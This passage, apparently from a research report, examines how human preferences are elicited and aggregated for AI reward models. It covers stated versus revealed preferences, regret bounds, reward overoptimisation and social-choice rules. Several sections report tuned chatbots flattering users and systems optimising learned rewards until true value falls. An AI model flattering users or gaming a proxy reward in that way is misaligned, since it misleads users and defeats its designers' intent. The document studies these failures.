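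A gap between what people report and what they choose can also come from how researchers measure the attributes. For example, to test whether people who value factual responses reward them, researchers need to measure how factual each response is. Chen and colleagues first used simple properties of the text, such as how many numbers and capitalised words it contained. Across seven attributes, people who gave an attribute higher priority hardly rewarded responses that scored higher on its text measure any more than others did. A one standard deviation increase in priority raised the reward by only 0.08 points on a 100-point scale.

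They then measured each attribute by how strongly other participants had perceived it in the same AI model's responses, and the figure rose to 0.93 points. A researcher with only the text measures might have concluded that people's stated priorities were unrelated to their ratings.

Even 0.93 points is small compared with the effect of length, which the survey of priorities did not cover. Responses one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher. People's written feedback was more useful here, since those who had asked for shorter responses in earlier conversations rewarded length less in later ones. To learn how long responses should be, a designer should therefore ask about length rather than general qualities such as helpfulness.

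Chen and colleagues also show that a reliability test can fail even when people have stable preferences. They found stable differences between people in how much they rewarded length and several other features. Yet when they estimated each person's weights separately from two random halves of that person's conversations, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02. Simulated people with stable differences of the same size produced correlations of 0.01 to 0.04, because a typical participant had only six conversations, too few to measure that person's preferences.

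### The same people two years later

In 2025, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu et al., 2026) resurveyed 530 people who had taken part in the original PRISM survey in 2023. Each participant was shown the statement they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, and 92 per cent agreed that it still reflected their preferences. The share who used chatbots every day had risen from 5 to 32 per cent over the same period, so the result suggests that broad preferences can survive a lot of new experience. But agreeing with an old statement is easier than writing the same one again, and 47 per cent of participants edited theirs when given the chance.

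Participants' judgements of particular chatbots were less consistent. They talked to four chatbots at once, then rated and ranked them. The ratings and rankings agreed on the best chatbot 69 per cent of the time, although participants gave them only minutes apart. The chatbot that participants said they liked best was also the one they spoke to first, or wrote to most, in only about 30 to 39 per cent of cases, compared with 25 per cent expected by chance. This is weak evidence that the reports were wrong, because participants may have chosen a chatbot out of curiosity or written to it more to correct a bad answer.

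The experiment also tested whether ratings from 2023 could predict what people would like in 2025. Kirk and colleagues tuned one model on everyone's ratings and another on the same ratings with adjustments for each individual. Participants then chose between single responses without knowing which model had written them.

| Model | Share of first choices |
|---|---|
| Tuned with individual adjustments | 31.8% |
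| Tuned on everyone's ratings | 28.5% |
| Not tuned | 22.0% |
| Not tuned, with a description of the user | 17.7% |

The old ratings were still useful, but mostly because they contained preferences that many people shared. The extra gain from individual adjustments was borderline statistically significant.

The tuned models flattered users more and wrote longer responses, and participants rewarded both. Successfully predicting these reactions therefore did not show that the models gave people what they would want on reflection. If R is a person's considered preference, a reward model can predict such reactions for years and still have a large elicitation gap.

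### Hypothetical and real choices

Participants in the kidney surveys were not making decisions about real patients. Boerstler and colleagues warn that doctors and kidney patients might answer differently. *PRISM-X* included a question about money, and the answers matched the ratings on which chatbot was best 72 per cent of the time. Nobody had to pay, however, so this agreement between two hypothetical answers does not show what people would do if the choice were real.

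Hypothetical bias is the difference between what people say they would choose and what they do choose when the choice has consequences. To measure it, designers have to follow the same people to a real decision. For example, if 100 dialysis patients say whether they would accept an imperfect kidney, and all of them later receive such an offer, designers can compare each patient's answer with their decision.

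| | Accepted the offer | Refused the offer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said they would accept | 55 | 25 | 80 |
| Said they would refuse | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The survey predicted 70 of the 100 decisions correctly, but predicting that everyone would accept would have got 60 right. The overall accuracy also doesn't show which decisions the survey got wrong. It identified 55 of the 60 acceptances but only 15 of the 40 refusals, so it overstated the acceptance rate by 20 percentage points.

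A survey can measure trade-offs correctly even if it gets the overall level of demand wrong. If commuters exaggerate how often they would use any new bus route, a survey will overstate passenger numbers on every route but may still rank the routes correctly. A planner could then use real passenger numbers from one route to correct the forecasts for the rest. The correction fails if people exaggerate more about some routes than others, for example because they want to seem supportive of a service for poorer areas.

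When patients' real choices differ from their survey answers, either could misrepresent their preferences. Patients may refuse a kidney because the offer came in the middle of the night and frightened them, or because their health has changed since the survey. Real choices can also reflect impulse, false beliefs or a lack of options, so designers should ask why the choices and answers differ before they adjust the surrogate to fit behaviour.

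### Constructed preferences and the elicitation gap

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference when asked for it, using whatever considerations seem relevant at that moment, rather than consulting a complete ranking of options in their heads. In support, Ghafouri and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people sometimes chose A over B but rated B higher. People's choices also depended on whether researchers described the same result as 90 per cent survival or 10 per cent mortality.

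Random utility models treat variation in a person's answers as noise around a stable value, so under these models a doctor who chooses A over B 75 per cent of the time has a weak preference for A. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this is often a reasonable way to treat constructed preferences, because the variation can reflect real considerations that come to mind at different times. But they object that the models cannot distinguish a doctor with a weak preference from one who has no view, or from one whose answers depend on how the question is worded.

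Suppose a survey asks two doctors to choose between treatments A and B, describing results as survival rates in half the questions and as mortality rates in the other half. Both doctors choose A 75 per cent of the time. The first does so with either description. The second always chooses A when given survival rates, and half the time when given mortality rates. A Bradley-Terry model puts A ahead by ln 3 = 1.10 for both. If the designers instead use survival rates in 80 per cent of the questions, the first doctor's figure stays at 1.10. The second doctor now chooses A 90 per cent of the time, and the figure doubles to ln 9 = 2.20, although the doctor responds to each description as before.

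The variation in the first doctor's answers is part of the fitting error, and collecting more answers will average it out. If there is still an elicitation gap, it must come from something else, such as a false belief about the treatments. Collecting more answers from the second doctor only gives a more precise estimate of a number that depends partly on the designers' mix of wordings.

Neither view fits all the evidence. People in the kidney studies were almost perfectly consistent on easy comparisons, which is hard to explain if they had no stable values at all. Their instability on close decisions fits both views, since when options differ little in value, either noise or whatever happens to stand out can more easily change the answer. Changes in wording are a better test because noise unrelated to the wording should average out. The PluriHarms results suggest construction, at least for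 some people and topics, but without exact repeats they cannot show how much.

The answer also affects what an elicitation gap means. If a lender has a stable value of 0.85 for refusing a loan and a rating task gives 0.5, the gap is 0.35, and a better method could close it. But the lender might give 0.5 in ratings and 0.85 in gambles, understand both tasks, and still stand by both answers after seeing the conflict. In that case, there may be no single R to compare the surrogate with, and the designer would have to justify the choice of method on other grounds, such as how closely the task resembles the decision the system will make.

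## How errors in the surrogate change the decision

An error in the surrogate does harm only if it leads the system to choose a worse action. In the loan example, the lender's ratings undervalued refusal by 0.35, but the regret from the wrong decision was only 0.05. A much smaller error can cause more regret, because regret depends on which options the error affects and on how hard the system searches for a high score.

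### The most that an error can cost

Let R(a) be the latent value of action a in a particular case, averaged over its possible outcomes, and let q(a) be the system's score for it. Assume that the outcome probabilities are correct, so that all errors concern preferences. If every score is within e of the latent value, choosing the top-scored action loses at most 2e. To prove this, call the truly best action B and the top-scored action T:

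R(B) ≤ q(B) + e, because no score is wrong by more than e

q(B) ≤ q(T), because T has the highest score

q(T) ≤ R(T) + e, because no score is wrong by more than e

Together these give R(B) ≤ R(T) + 2e, so the regret, R(B) − R(T), is at most 2e.

The loss can exceed e, the largest error in any score, because the system may both underrate the best action and overrate another. Suppose two actions are worth 0.70 and 0.51, and the system scores them 0.60 and 0.61. Each score is off by 0.10, but the system picks the second action and loses 0.19.

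The error on any action is at most its fitting error plus its elicitation gap, so the regret is at most twice the sum of the largest fitting error and the largest gap. The table assumes that the largest gap is 0.15, and that the largest fitting error is 0.10 with 100 answers and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of answers.

| Answers | Largest fitting error | Largest elicitation gap | Limit on regret |
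|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

The first 300 extra answers lower the limit by 0.10, and no number of further answers can lower it by more than another 0.10.

Even the fitting error may not disappear with more data if the model has the wrong form. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies ratings that combine a judgement of the action with an effect that depends only on the case. For example, a doctor might rate every treatment lower when the patient is very ill. If the model cannot represent this case effect, the paper's error bound for a model fitted to the raw ratings includes a term that does not shrink as ratings are added. The term disappears when the model learns from differences between ratings of the same case, because the case effect cancels. Differences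 can also give noisier estimates, so they are not always the better choice.

Shared errors also make the 2e limit too loose. If every score is 0.2 too low, the limit on regret is 0.4, but the system still picks the best action. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (Ariq and Ahmad, 2026) proves a tighter limit, which is that regret is at most the error in the estimated difference between the best action and the chosen one. In the loan example, refusing is really 0.05 better than lending but is rated 0.30 worse. The error in the difference is 0.35, half the 0.70 that the 2e limit allows.

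One experiment tested how far a simulator's errors cancel when it is used to compare control programs for each of two simulated robots. For programs from the same training run, the error in the estimated difference between two programs was 67 per cent of the sum of their separate errors for one robot and 11 per cent for the other. The experiment involved no human preferences, but the same arithmetic applies to errors in estimating them.

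### Why a small average error is no protection

In the 2e limit, e is the largest error on any action, but reward models are usually tested on their average error. Suppose a system scores 100 actions. It correctly scores 99 of them at 0.6, but scores the last one at 1.0 when its true value is 0.1. The mean error is only 0.9/100 = 0.009, but the system picks the last action because it has the highest score, so the regret is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5.

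A score of 0.61 for the bad action would be enough for the system to choose it, and the mistake would be even harder to see because the mean error would be only 0.0051. The framework of Vineis and colleagues limits a reward model's error only on average, so it permits both cases.

If designers checked 20 of the 100 actions at random, they would still have an 80 per cent chance of missing the bad one. They would find the mistake with a single question if they checked the top-scored action.

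Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a general result of this kind for systems that choose among answers from a language model. They measure the reward model's quality by its mean squared error, ε², over the answers that the language model normally gives. They then compare the system with a better policy, and use a number C to measure how rarely the language model produces that policy's answers. If the policy always gives one answer, and the language model gives that answer once in 100 tries, C is 100. For any selection method and any C of at least 16 that the language model allows, some combination of true reward and reward model has this mean squared error and makes the method lose at least

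¼ · √(C · ε²)

In the example with 100 actions, ε² is 0.9²/100 = 0.0081. With C = 100, the formula gives ¼ × √0.81 = 0.225. So designers who know only the average error cannot rule out a loss of 0.225, even if they use a cleverer rule than picking the action with the highest score. This is the worst case, and many reward models with the same average error would lead to much smaller losses.

Huang and colleagues also show that generating more candidate answers can make the result worse. In one test on school mathematics problems, the system generated several solutions and returned the one that its reward model scored highest. As the number of solutions grew, accuracy first rose and then fell, even though the winning scores were high. A larger set of solutions was more likely to include one that the reward model badly overrated.

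The surrogate's average error is misleading because designers measure it on one set of options while the system acts on another. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives a bound on regret that separates the reward model's error on labelled options from a coverage factor, which becomes very large if the optimised system often picks options that are rare in the labelled data. More labels of the usual kind reduce the error on labelled options but may leave the coverage factor unchanged.

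### Why the winner is usually overrated

Even errors that average zero tend to inflate the chosen action's score, because the system is more likely to choose an action whose error raises its score. If n actions are equally good and their scores contain independent, normally distributed errors with the same standard deviation, the system picks the action with the largest error. The probability that all n errors are below z standard deviations is Φ(z)ⁿ, where Φ(z) is the probability that a single error is below z standard deviations. This formula determines the average of the largest error. The last column assumes that the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1.

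| Equally good actions | Average overrating of the winner, in standard deviations | Average overrating if the standard deviation is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.32 |

The choice causes no regret here because the actions are equally good. But a designer who reported the highest score as the stakeholder's expected satisfaction would overstate that satisfaction, and the overstatement would grow with the length of the list.

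When the actions differ in value, the system also loses something. Suppose the true values have a mean of μ, and both the values and the errors are independent and normal. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the average true value of an action with score q:

μ + (q − μ) × variance of values/(variance of values + variance of errors)

If true values and surrogate errors have the same standard deviation, an action's true value exceeds the mean by, on average, only half as much as its score does. Suppose μ is 0.5 and both standard deviations are 0.1. With 10 actions, the highest-scoring one has an average score of 0.72 and an average true value of 0.61, while the best action averages 0.65. With 100 actions, the highest-scoring one has an average score of 0.85 and an average true value of 0.68, while the best averages 0.75. The longer list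 raises average regret from about 0.05 to 0.07, but the stakeholder still gets a better action on average.

Adding actions to the list can make the stakeholder worse off if the system knows less about them. Suppose 90 familiar actions are worth 0.6 each, and their scores have a standard deviation of 0.05 because people have rated many similar ones. Ten unfamiliar actions are worth 0.5 each, and their scores have a standard deviation of 0.2. An unfamiliar action will get the highest score about three times in four. Without the unfamiliar actions, the regret would be zero because the familiar ones are all worth the same.

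The effect of a longer list depends on the options. When Ariq and Ahmad increased the number of control programs from 8 to 32, the average regret from picking the one with the highest score fell for one robot and rose by three-quarters for the other.

Designers can remove part of the overrating by collecting new answers about the winner, since these do not share the chance errors that put it first. This corrects for fitting error but not for an elicitation gap, which usually favours a particular kind of option. For example, if people rate long chatbot responses more highly than they would on reflection, the winner will tend to be a long response, and new ratings will be too high for the same reason as the old ones.

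### Leaving out something people care about

So far the system has chosen from a fixed list. A system that can reshape the options, such as one that runs a social media feed, can do more damage if its objective leaves something out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this with a person who cares about several attributes of the world and always wants more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point one attribute can rise only if another falls. The system's objective rises with each attribute it includes but leaves out at least one, and the system improves that objective as far as it can.

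If such a system reaches a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the system could lower one further and use the freed resources to raise an included attribute. The person may still be better off overall if the included attributes matter enough.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main result gives two conditions under which the person ends up worse off. The first is that any sufficiently extreme change to the world is either impossible or bad for the person. Formally, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states that reach at least that level must be closed and bounded. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. When both hold, the person's utility eventually drops below any given level, regardless of which attributes the objective includes or how the system optimises it.

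One of their examples is a feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The designer's utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The objective includes only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure. Suppose the feed starts with revenue and quality at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, and none of the four can fall below 0.

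| Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | System's objective | Designer's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 16.0 |
| 3.0 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 18.8 |
| 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 6.5 | 2.8 | 13.0 | 18.6 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The objective rises throughout, but utility peaks at 20 and then falls below its starting value. The higher an attribute already is, the more resources it takes to raise it by another point. At the start, giving up a small amount of diversity frees enough resources to gain about seven times as much revenue. Once all four attributes reach 5, the exchange is one for one, and after that each further point of revenue requires giving up more than a point of diversity.

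A designer who tested this system early would find that it worked well. The incomplete objective is useful up to the third row, and the harm comes from continuing to optimise it. Preventing the system from changing the omitted attributes would also avoid the harm, but in this example it would prevent the benefit too. With diversity and well-being fixed at 7, almost all the resources are in use, so the objective cannot rise above 2.

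The result applies less directly to a system that chooses which of ten patients gets a kidney. Such a system cannot create a patient with extreme attributes, so the harm in any one case is no greater than the difference between choosing the best and the worst patient on the list. The danger increases if people adapt to the system. For instance, if a lender's model rewards a long credit history but ignores applicants' debt, applicants may open more accounts than they can manage.

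### Measurements of reward overoptimisation

Overoptimisation happens when a system improves its score on a learned reward model so far that the true reward falls. Measuring this requires knowing the true reward, and collecting enough human judgements to estimate it is expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its outputs, used these to select a chatbot's answers or train the chatbot, and scored the resulting answers with the large model.

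The large model's score rose at first and then fell as the chatbot's answers were optimised further against a small model. When the system picked the best of n answers, the gain in the large model's score closely followed

gain = d · (α − β · d)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far selection moves the answers from those the chatbot would otherwise give. As n increases, so does d, reaching 2.4 when the system picks the best of 1,000 answers. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data on up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

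Independent normal errors cannot explain the fall, because with such errors a higher score always means a higher true value on average. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike any in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps.

In this report's terms, the large model's judgements are the surrogate S, the small model is q, and the experiment has no R. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out a further source of overoptimisation, any mismatch between people's labels and what they actually want. The fall they measured therefore came from fitting error alone.

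They also found that more training data generally helped, but they could not find a simple rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one, in which the largest achievable gain from M comparisons grows roughly with √(log M). The gain is limited because M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, so even a system that learned the quality of these answers perfectly could do no better than choose the best one for the question. If quality is normally distributed, the best of n answers exceeds the average by roughly √(2 · ln n) standard deviations when n is large, so each additional comparison adds less than the one before.

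To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and trained smaller models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. For the smallest model, √(log M) explained 99 per cent of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 80 per cent for √M and 57 per cent for M. Log M did almost as well, so the exact formula for that model is uncertain, but the returns from more data clearly diminish. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, would raise it by only about 40 per cent. The pattern was similar when random noise reversed a third of the labels.

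The rule also implies that designers with little data should optimise less. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so a system that picks the best of n answers can increase n roughly in proportion to that number. But a large model again defined what counted as a good answer, so this advice addresses only fitting error. With an elicitation gap, the true reward could start to fall sooner, and extra comparisons would not necessarily delay the fall.

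### When the gap is harmless

*ARCANE* (Masters, Grześkiewicz and Albrecht, 2026) notes that a surrogate leads to the same best choice as the stakeholder's utility if both rank all the possible outputs in the same order. The elicitation gap then causes no regret. For example, if three treatments have utilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, surrogate scores of 0.6, 0.55 and 0.1 still lead to the first treatment, despite an error of 0.3 on it.

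When results are uncertain, ratings can put the outcomes in the right order and still favour the wrong action, as the lender's ratings did with repayment, refusal and default.

If no score is wrong by more than e, the top-scored action must also be the best one when it leads every other action by more than 2e, because errors in two scores can change the gap between them by at most 2e. For example, if e is 0.15 and the scores are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, the first action leads by 0.4, which is more than 0.3, so it is the best. If the second score were 0.7, the lead would be only 0.2, and the second action might be better.

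When options are close together, mistakes are more likely but often cheap. Suppose loan applicants' chances of repayment are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A system that values refusal at 0.5 instead of 0.85 wrongly lends to 35 per cent of them. The loss ranges from nothing, for applicants near 0.85, to 0.35 for those near 0.5, so the average over all applicants is

0.35 × 0.35/2 = 0.061

If a better method halved the gap, the system would make half as many mistakes, and the average loss per mistake would also halve. The overall loss would fall by three-quarters, to 0.015, so even an imperfect correction can be worthwhile. This calculation depends on having only two actions and an even spread of applicants, and the result would be worse if most applicants had chances just above 0.5.

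### A sensitivity check

Designers cannot calculate the regret without knowing R, but they can find out how large an error in the surrogate would change a decision. They take a sample of real cases and work out the value at which the system would switch actions in each one. In the loan example, lending is worth the chance of repayment, p, so the system should refuse if refusal is worth more than p. For an applicant whose chance of repayment is 0.8, the rating of 0.5 for refusal could be as much as 0.3 too low without affecting the decision.

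Eliciting the same value with a different method can test whether an error of that size is plausible. The table compares the lender's rating of 0.5 with the 0.85 elicited with gambles.

| Chance of repayment | Decision if refusal is worth 0.5 | Decision if refusal is worth 0.85 | Loss from lending if 0.85 is right | Loss from refusing if 0.5 is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | Refuse | Refuse | – | – |
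| 0.60 | Lend | Refuse | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 0.80 | Lend | Refuse | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 0.90 | Lend | Lend | – | – |

The first and last applicants get the same decision under either method, so designers do not need to settle which method is right for them. The decisions for the two middle applicants depend on the method. Lending is the riskier mistake at 0.60 and refusing is the riskier mistake at 0.80, and a cautious decision rule needs this information. Designers should also report what share of real cases falls in this middle group. However, comparing the two methods will not reveal a bias they share.

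To check for fitting error, designers can refit the reward model on many random resamples of the answers and count how often the chosen action changes. They can also train several models and look for options on which the models disagree. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) automates this search with two language models. One writes a response meant to make the preference models agree, and the other writes an alternative meant to make them disagree. In small experiments with an artificial source of preferences, disagreement was a useful sign of error, and the search found more cases in which the models' average prediction reversed a clear preference. But preference models can agree and still be wrong, especially if they all learned from the same biased answers.

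Omitted attributes need a separate check. In the earlier kidney example, patient A was ahead of patient B by 1.5 points, and each year of life gained counted for 0.1. Suppose the survey did not mention that B is caring for a young child. The decision would change if caring for a child were worth more than 1.5 points, the equivalent of 15 extra years of life. Designers can ask respondents directly whether it should count that much. If many say yes, the attribute belongs in the model.

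## Combining the preferences of several stakeholders

When stakeholders disagree, designers can fit one reward model to everyone's answers, or fit a model for each stakeholder and combine the models' scores with a rule. A pooled model is simpler, and it is how developers usually train chatbots. But pooling also settles the disagreements, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, 2026) points out that it hides how they are settled.

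### One model for everyone

Suppose a hospital has to choose between policies A and B. Policy A is better by 1 point for 60 per cent of patients and worse by 10 points for the other 40 per cent. If all patients choose the policy that is better for them, A wins 60 per cent of comparisons, and a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the pooled answers puts it ahead by ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. On average, however, patients are better off under B by 3.4 points:

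0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−10) = −3.4

More answers of this kind would not help, because each one records which policy a patient prefers but not by how much. Noisy answers also contain information about the strength of a preference. If patients choose with Bradley-Terry noise and a consistency k of 1, those who gain 1 point from A pick it 73 per cent of the time, while those who lose 10 almost never do. A then wins 44 per cent of comparisons, and the pooled model favours B.

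*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. A model trained on everyone's feedback therefore learns to leave the grants out. This slightly improves the advice for most users but seriously harms the few who need the money.

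They prove that a pooled Bradley-Terry model ranks options by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons that an option wins against the others. The proof assumes unlimited answers and equally frequent pairs. The result follows from how the model fits the data. For each option a, the best-fitting utilities make the model's predicted wins match the observed ones:

Σ_b (observed share choosing a over b) = Σ_b 1/(1 + exp(−(u_a − u_b)))

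The right-hand side rises with u_a, so an option with more wins gets a higher utility.

The Borda count can make the choice between two options depend on a third. Suppose the hospital adds policy C, which the 60 per cent rank last and the 40 per cent rank between B and A. A beats both B and C in 60 per cent of comparisons, so its Borda count is 0.6. B beats A in 40 per cent and C in all of them, so its count is 0.7. B now comes first, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B and nobody prefers C to B. Here the extra policy happens to lead to the better choice. If the majority had ranked C between A and B and the minority had ranked it last, adding C would have widened A's lead.

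Vineis and colleagues cite the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can always respect unanimous preferences, ignore irrelevant options and avoid giving one person complete control.

Pooled comparisons rank options by average utility if people's disagreements about each option are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover that ranking from comparisons that don't identify who made them, even if the comparisons contain no errors. Fitting a model to pooled ratings would recover it, but only if everyone used the rating scale the same way. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that giving full weight to a minority's extreme preferences can be dangerous too.

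Designers can at least detect conflicts in pooled preference data. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models that estimate a range of utilities for each chatbot response instead of a single number. The training data combined comparisons by people who judged helpfulness with comparisons by people who judged harmlessness. In one version, the responses explained 89 per cent of the variation in utility when the model was trained on the helpfulness data alone, 77 per cent with the harmlessness data alone, and 53 per cent with both. The drop shows that the pooled data contain a conflict.

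An ordinary model trained on the pooled data scored the harmful response above the safe one for 25 per cent of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, compared with 4 per cent for a model trained only on harmlessness. Penalising responses with a wide range of utilities reduced that share to 20 or 13 per cent, depending on the version, and lowered accuracy on helpfulness by about 2 percentage points.

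### How much comparisons can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much average utility a system can lose by learning from comparisons. Their measure, called distortion, is the highest average utility that any choice could achieve divided by the average utility of what the system chooses. A distortion of 2 means that people get half of what was possible. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and each person chooses with Bradley-Terry noise. If each person answers one question and there are many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

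(k/2) · (1 + e^(−k))/(1 − e^(−k))

even with unlimited people. Borda's distortion is at most the square of this figure.

| Consistency, k | Chance of choosing an option worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best guarantee of any method | Upper limit for Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

The guarantee worsens as people become more consistent, because their mistakes are what reveals the strength of their preferences. Suppose k is 5, and a fifth of people value option A at 1 and every other option at 0. The rest value A at 0 and every other option at 0.1. The minority chooses A 99.3 per cent of the time and the majority 38 per cent, so A wins almost exactly half of its comparisons:

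0.2 × 0.993 + 0.8 × 0.378 = 0.50

All the other comparisons are even too, so a system cannot identify A from the data. Yet A's average utility is 0.2, which is 2.5 times the others' 0.08.

A voting rule called maximal lotteries achieves the best possible guarantee. It picks an option at random, with probabilities chosen so that no alternative would win more than half of its comparisons against the pick. The standard method for training chatbots can do much worse than the table shows, because it also keeps the chatbot close to its original behaviour. If most comparisons involve a response that the chatbot can hardly ever give, the reward model may misjudge the responses the chatbot can give, and distortion can then grow exponentially with k.

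These are worst cases, and losses in practice may be much smaller. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) tested a version of maximal lotteries on people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person and used other ratings to measure the results. The average distortion in the worst-served group was 1.28 when everyone got the same lottery, and 1.08 when the system could use different lotteries for different groups. Tailoring works for coffee because one person's cup does not affect anyone else's, but a hospital with one kidney to allocate must still choose between patients.

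### Separate models and the problem of scale

Training a separate reward model for each stakeholder keeps their disagreements visible, but designers then need a common scale to combine the scores. Vineis and colleagues scale every stakeholder's scores from 0 to 1 and say this involves no loss of generality. That is true for a single stakeholder, whose best action does not depend on the scale, but when a system averages several stakeholders' scores, the scale determines how much each stakeholder counts.

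In the hospital example with only policies A and B, scaling gives each patient's preferred policy a 1 and the other a 0, so a loss of 10 points counts no more than a gain of 1. The averages are 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. The table adds policy C and scales the scores again.

| Policy | Value to the 60% | Scaled | Value to the 40% | Scaled | Average of scaled scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
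| B | 9 | 0.9 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.94 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.20 |

B now wins easily. Adding policy C widened the range of the majority's scores, which reduced their normalized difference between A and B from 1 to 0.1. The result matches the real averages only because the best and worst policies now differ by 10 points for both groups.

Designers could instead set the scale once, using every outcome that might occur across all cases. In a case where a bank might lose a small sum and an applicant might lose a home, the bank's preferences would then count for less than the applicant's. But the designers would still assume that the worst possible outcome is equally bad for both.

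Economists have long disagreed about whether utilities can be compared between people. Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that no observation can show that one person's satisfaction is greater than another's, so any such comparison is a value judgement. Harsanyi thought people make these comparisons constantly, by imagining themselves in someone else's position. A nurse who treats a broken leg before a mild headache is comparing two patients' suffering, and few people would call the decision arbitrary.

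Robbins's objection is a serious problem for reward models, because a stakeholder who answers comparisons consistently can seem to care more than one who answers carelessly. But refusing to compare utilities does not make a system neutral, because treating everyone's utility range as equal is also a comparison, and often a less defensible one than the nurse's.

### Four rules on one table

Suppose a health service can offer a family weekly home visits, monthly visits or advice by phone. The table gives invented expected scores for the three stakeholders in the infant-health example of Vineis and colleagues, followed by the result under each of four rules.

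| Action | Parent | Policy maker | Provider | Average | Lowest score | Product | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly visits | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.086 | 4 |
| Monthly visits | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.154 | 3 |
| Phone advice | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.135 | 2 |

Averaging selects weekly visits because the parent's large gain outweighs the provider's loss. Maximin ranks actions by how well they serve the least satisfied stakeholder and selects phone advice. Nash bargaining selects monthly visits, which maximise the product of the stakeholders' gains over what each would get without an agreement (set at 0 in the table). Borda gives an action 2 points for each first place and 1 for each second place, and selects weekly visits.

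Rescaling one stakeholder's scores changes the result under some rules but not others. If the parent had used only the lower half of the scale, halving every score they gave, the average would switch to phone advice and maximin to monthly visits. The Nash bargaining result would stay the same because every product would also be halved. The Borda result would stay the same because Borda uses only the order of the options.

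Nash bargaining avoids the problem of scale, but its result depends on what each stakeholder gets if they fail to agree. If the provider would get 0.35 without an agreement, its gain from monthly visits would be only 0.05, and the rule would choose phone advice. The rule therefore favours stakeholders who would do well without a deal, which may be reasonable between companies but is hard to defend between a hospital and a patient.

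Small errors in a reward model can change the result under any of the four rules. In each row below, one score is 0.06 lower and the others are unchanged.

| Score lowered by 0.06 | Average | Maximin | Nash bargaining | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Weekly | Phone | Monthly | Weekly |
| Parent's score for weekly visits | **Monthly** | Phone | Monthly | Weekly |
| Parent's score for phone advice | Weekly | **Monthly** | Monthly | Weekly |
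| Provider's score for monthly visits | Weekly | Phone | **Phone** | Weekly |
| Policy maker's score for weekly visits | **Monthly** | Phone | Monthly | **Monthly** |

If every stakeholder's score is within e of its true value, so are the average and the lowest score for each action. The 2e limit on regret therefore applies to both rules, provided regret is measured as the loss in the quantity the rule maximises. Borda has no such limit, because a tiny error can swap two actions in a ranking. But even a large error does not affect the Borda result if it leaves the order unchanged, so Borda may suit designers who trust people's rankings more than their scores.

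### Models that vote: WeBuildAI

The charity 412 Food Rescue sends volunteer drivers to collect surplus food and take it to organisations that feed people in need. Its staff had to weigh short journeys against greater need and did so inconsistently. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (*WeBuildAI*, 2019) worked for a year with staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations to build an algorithm that recommends where each donation should go.

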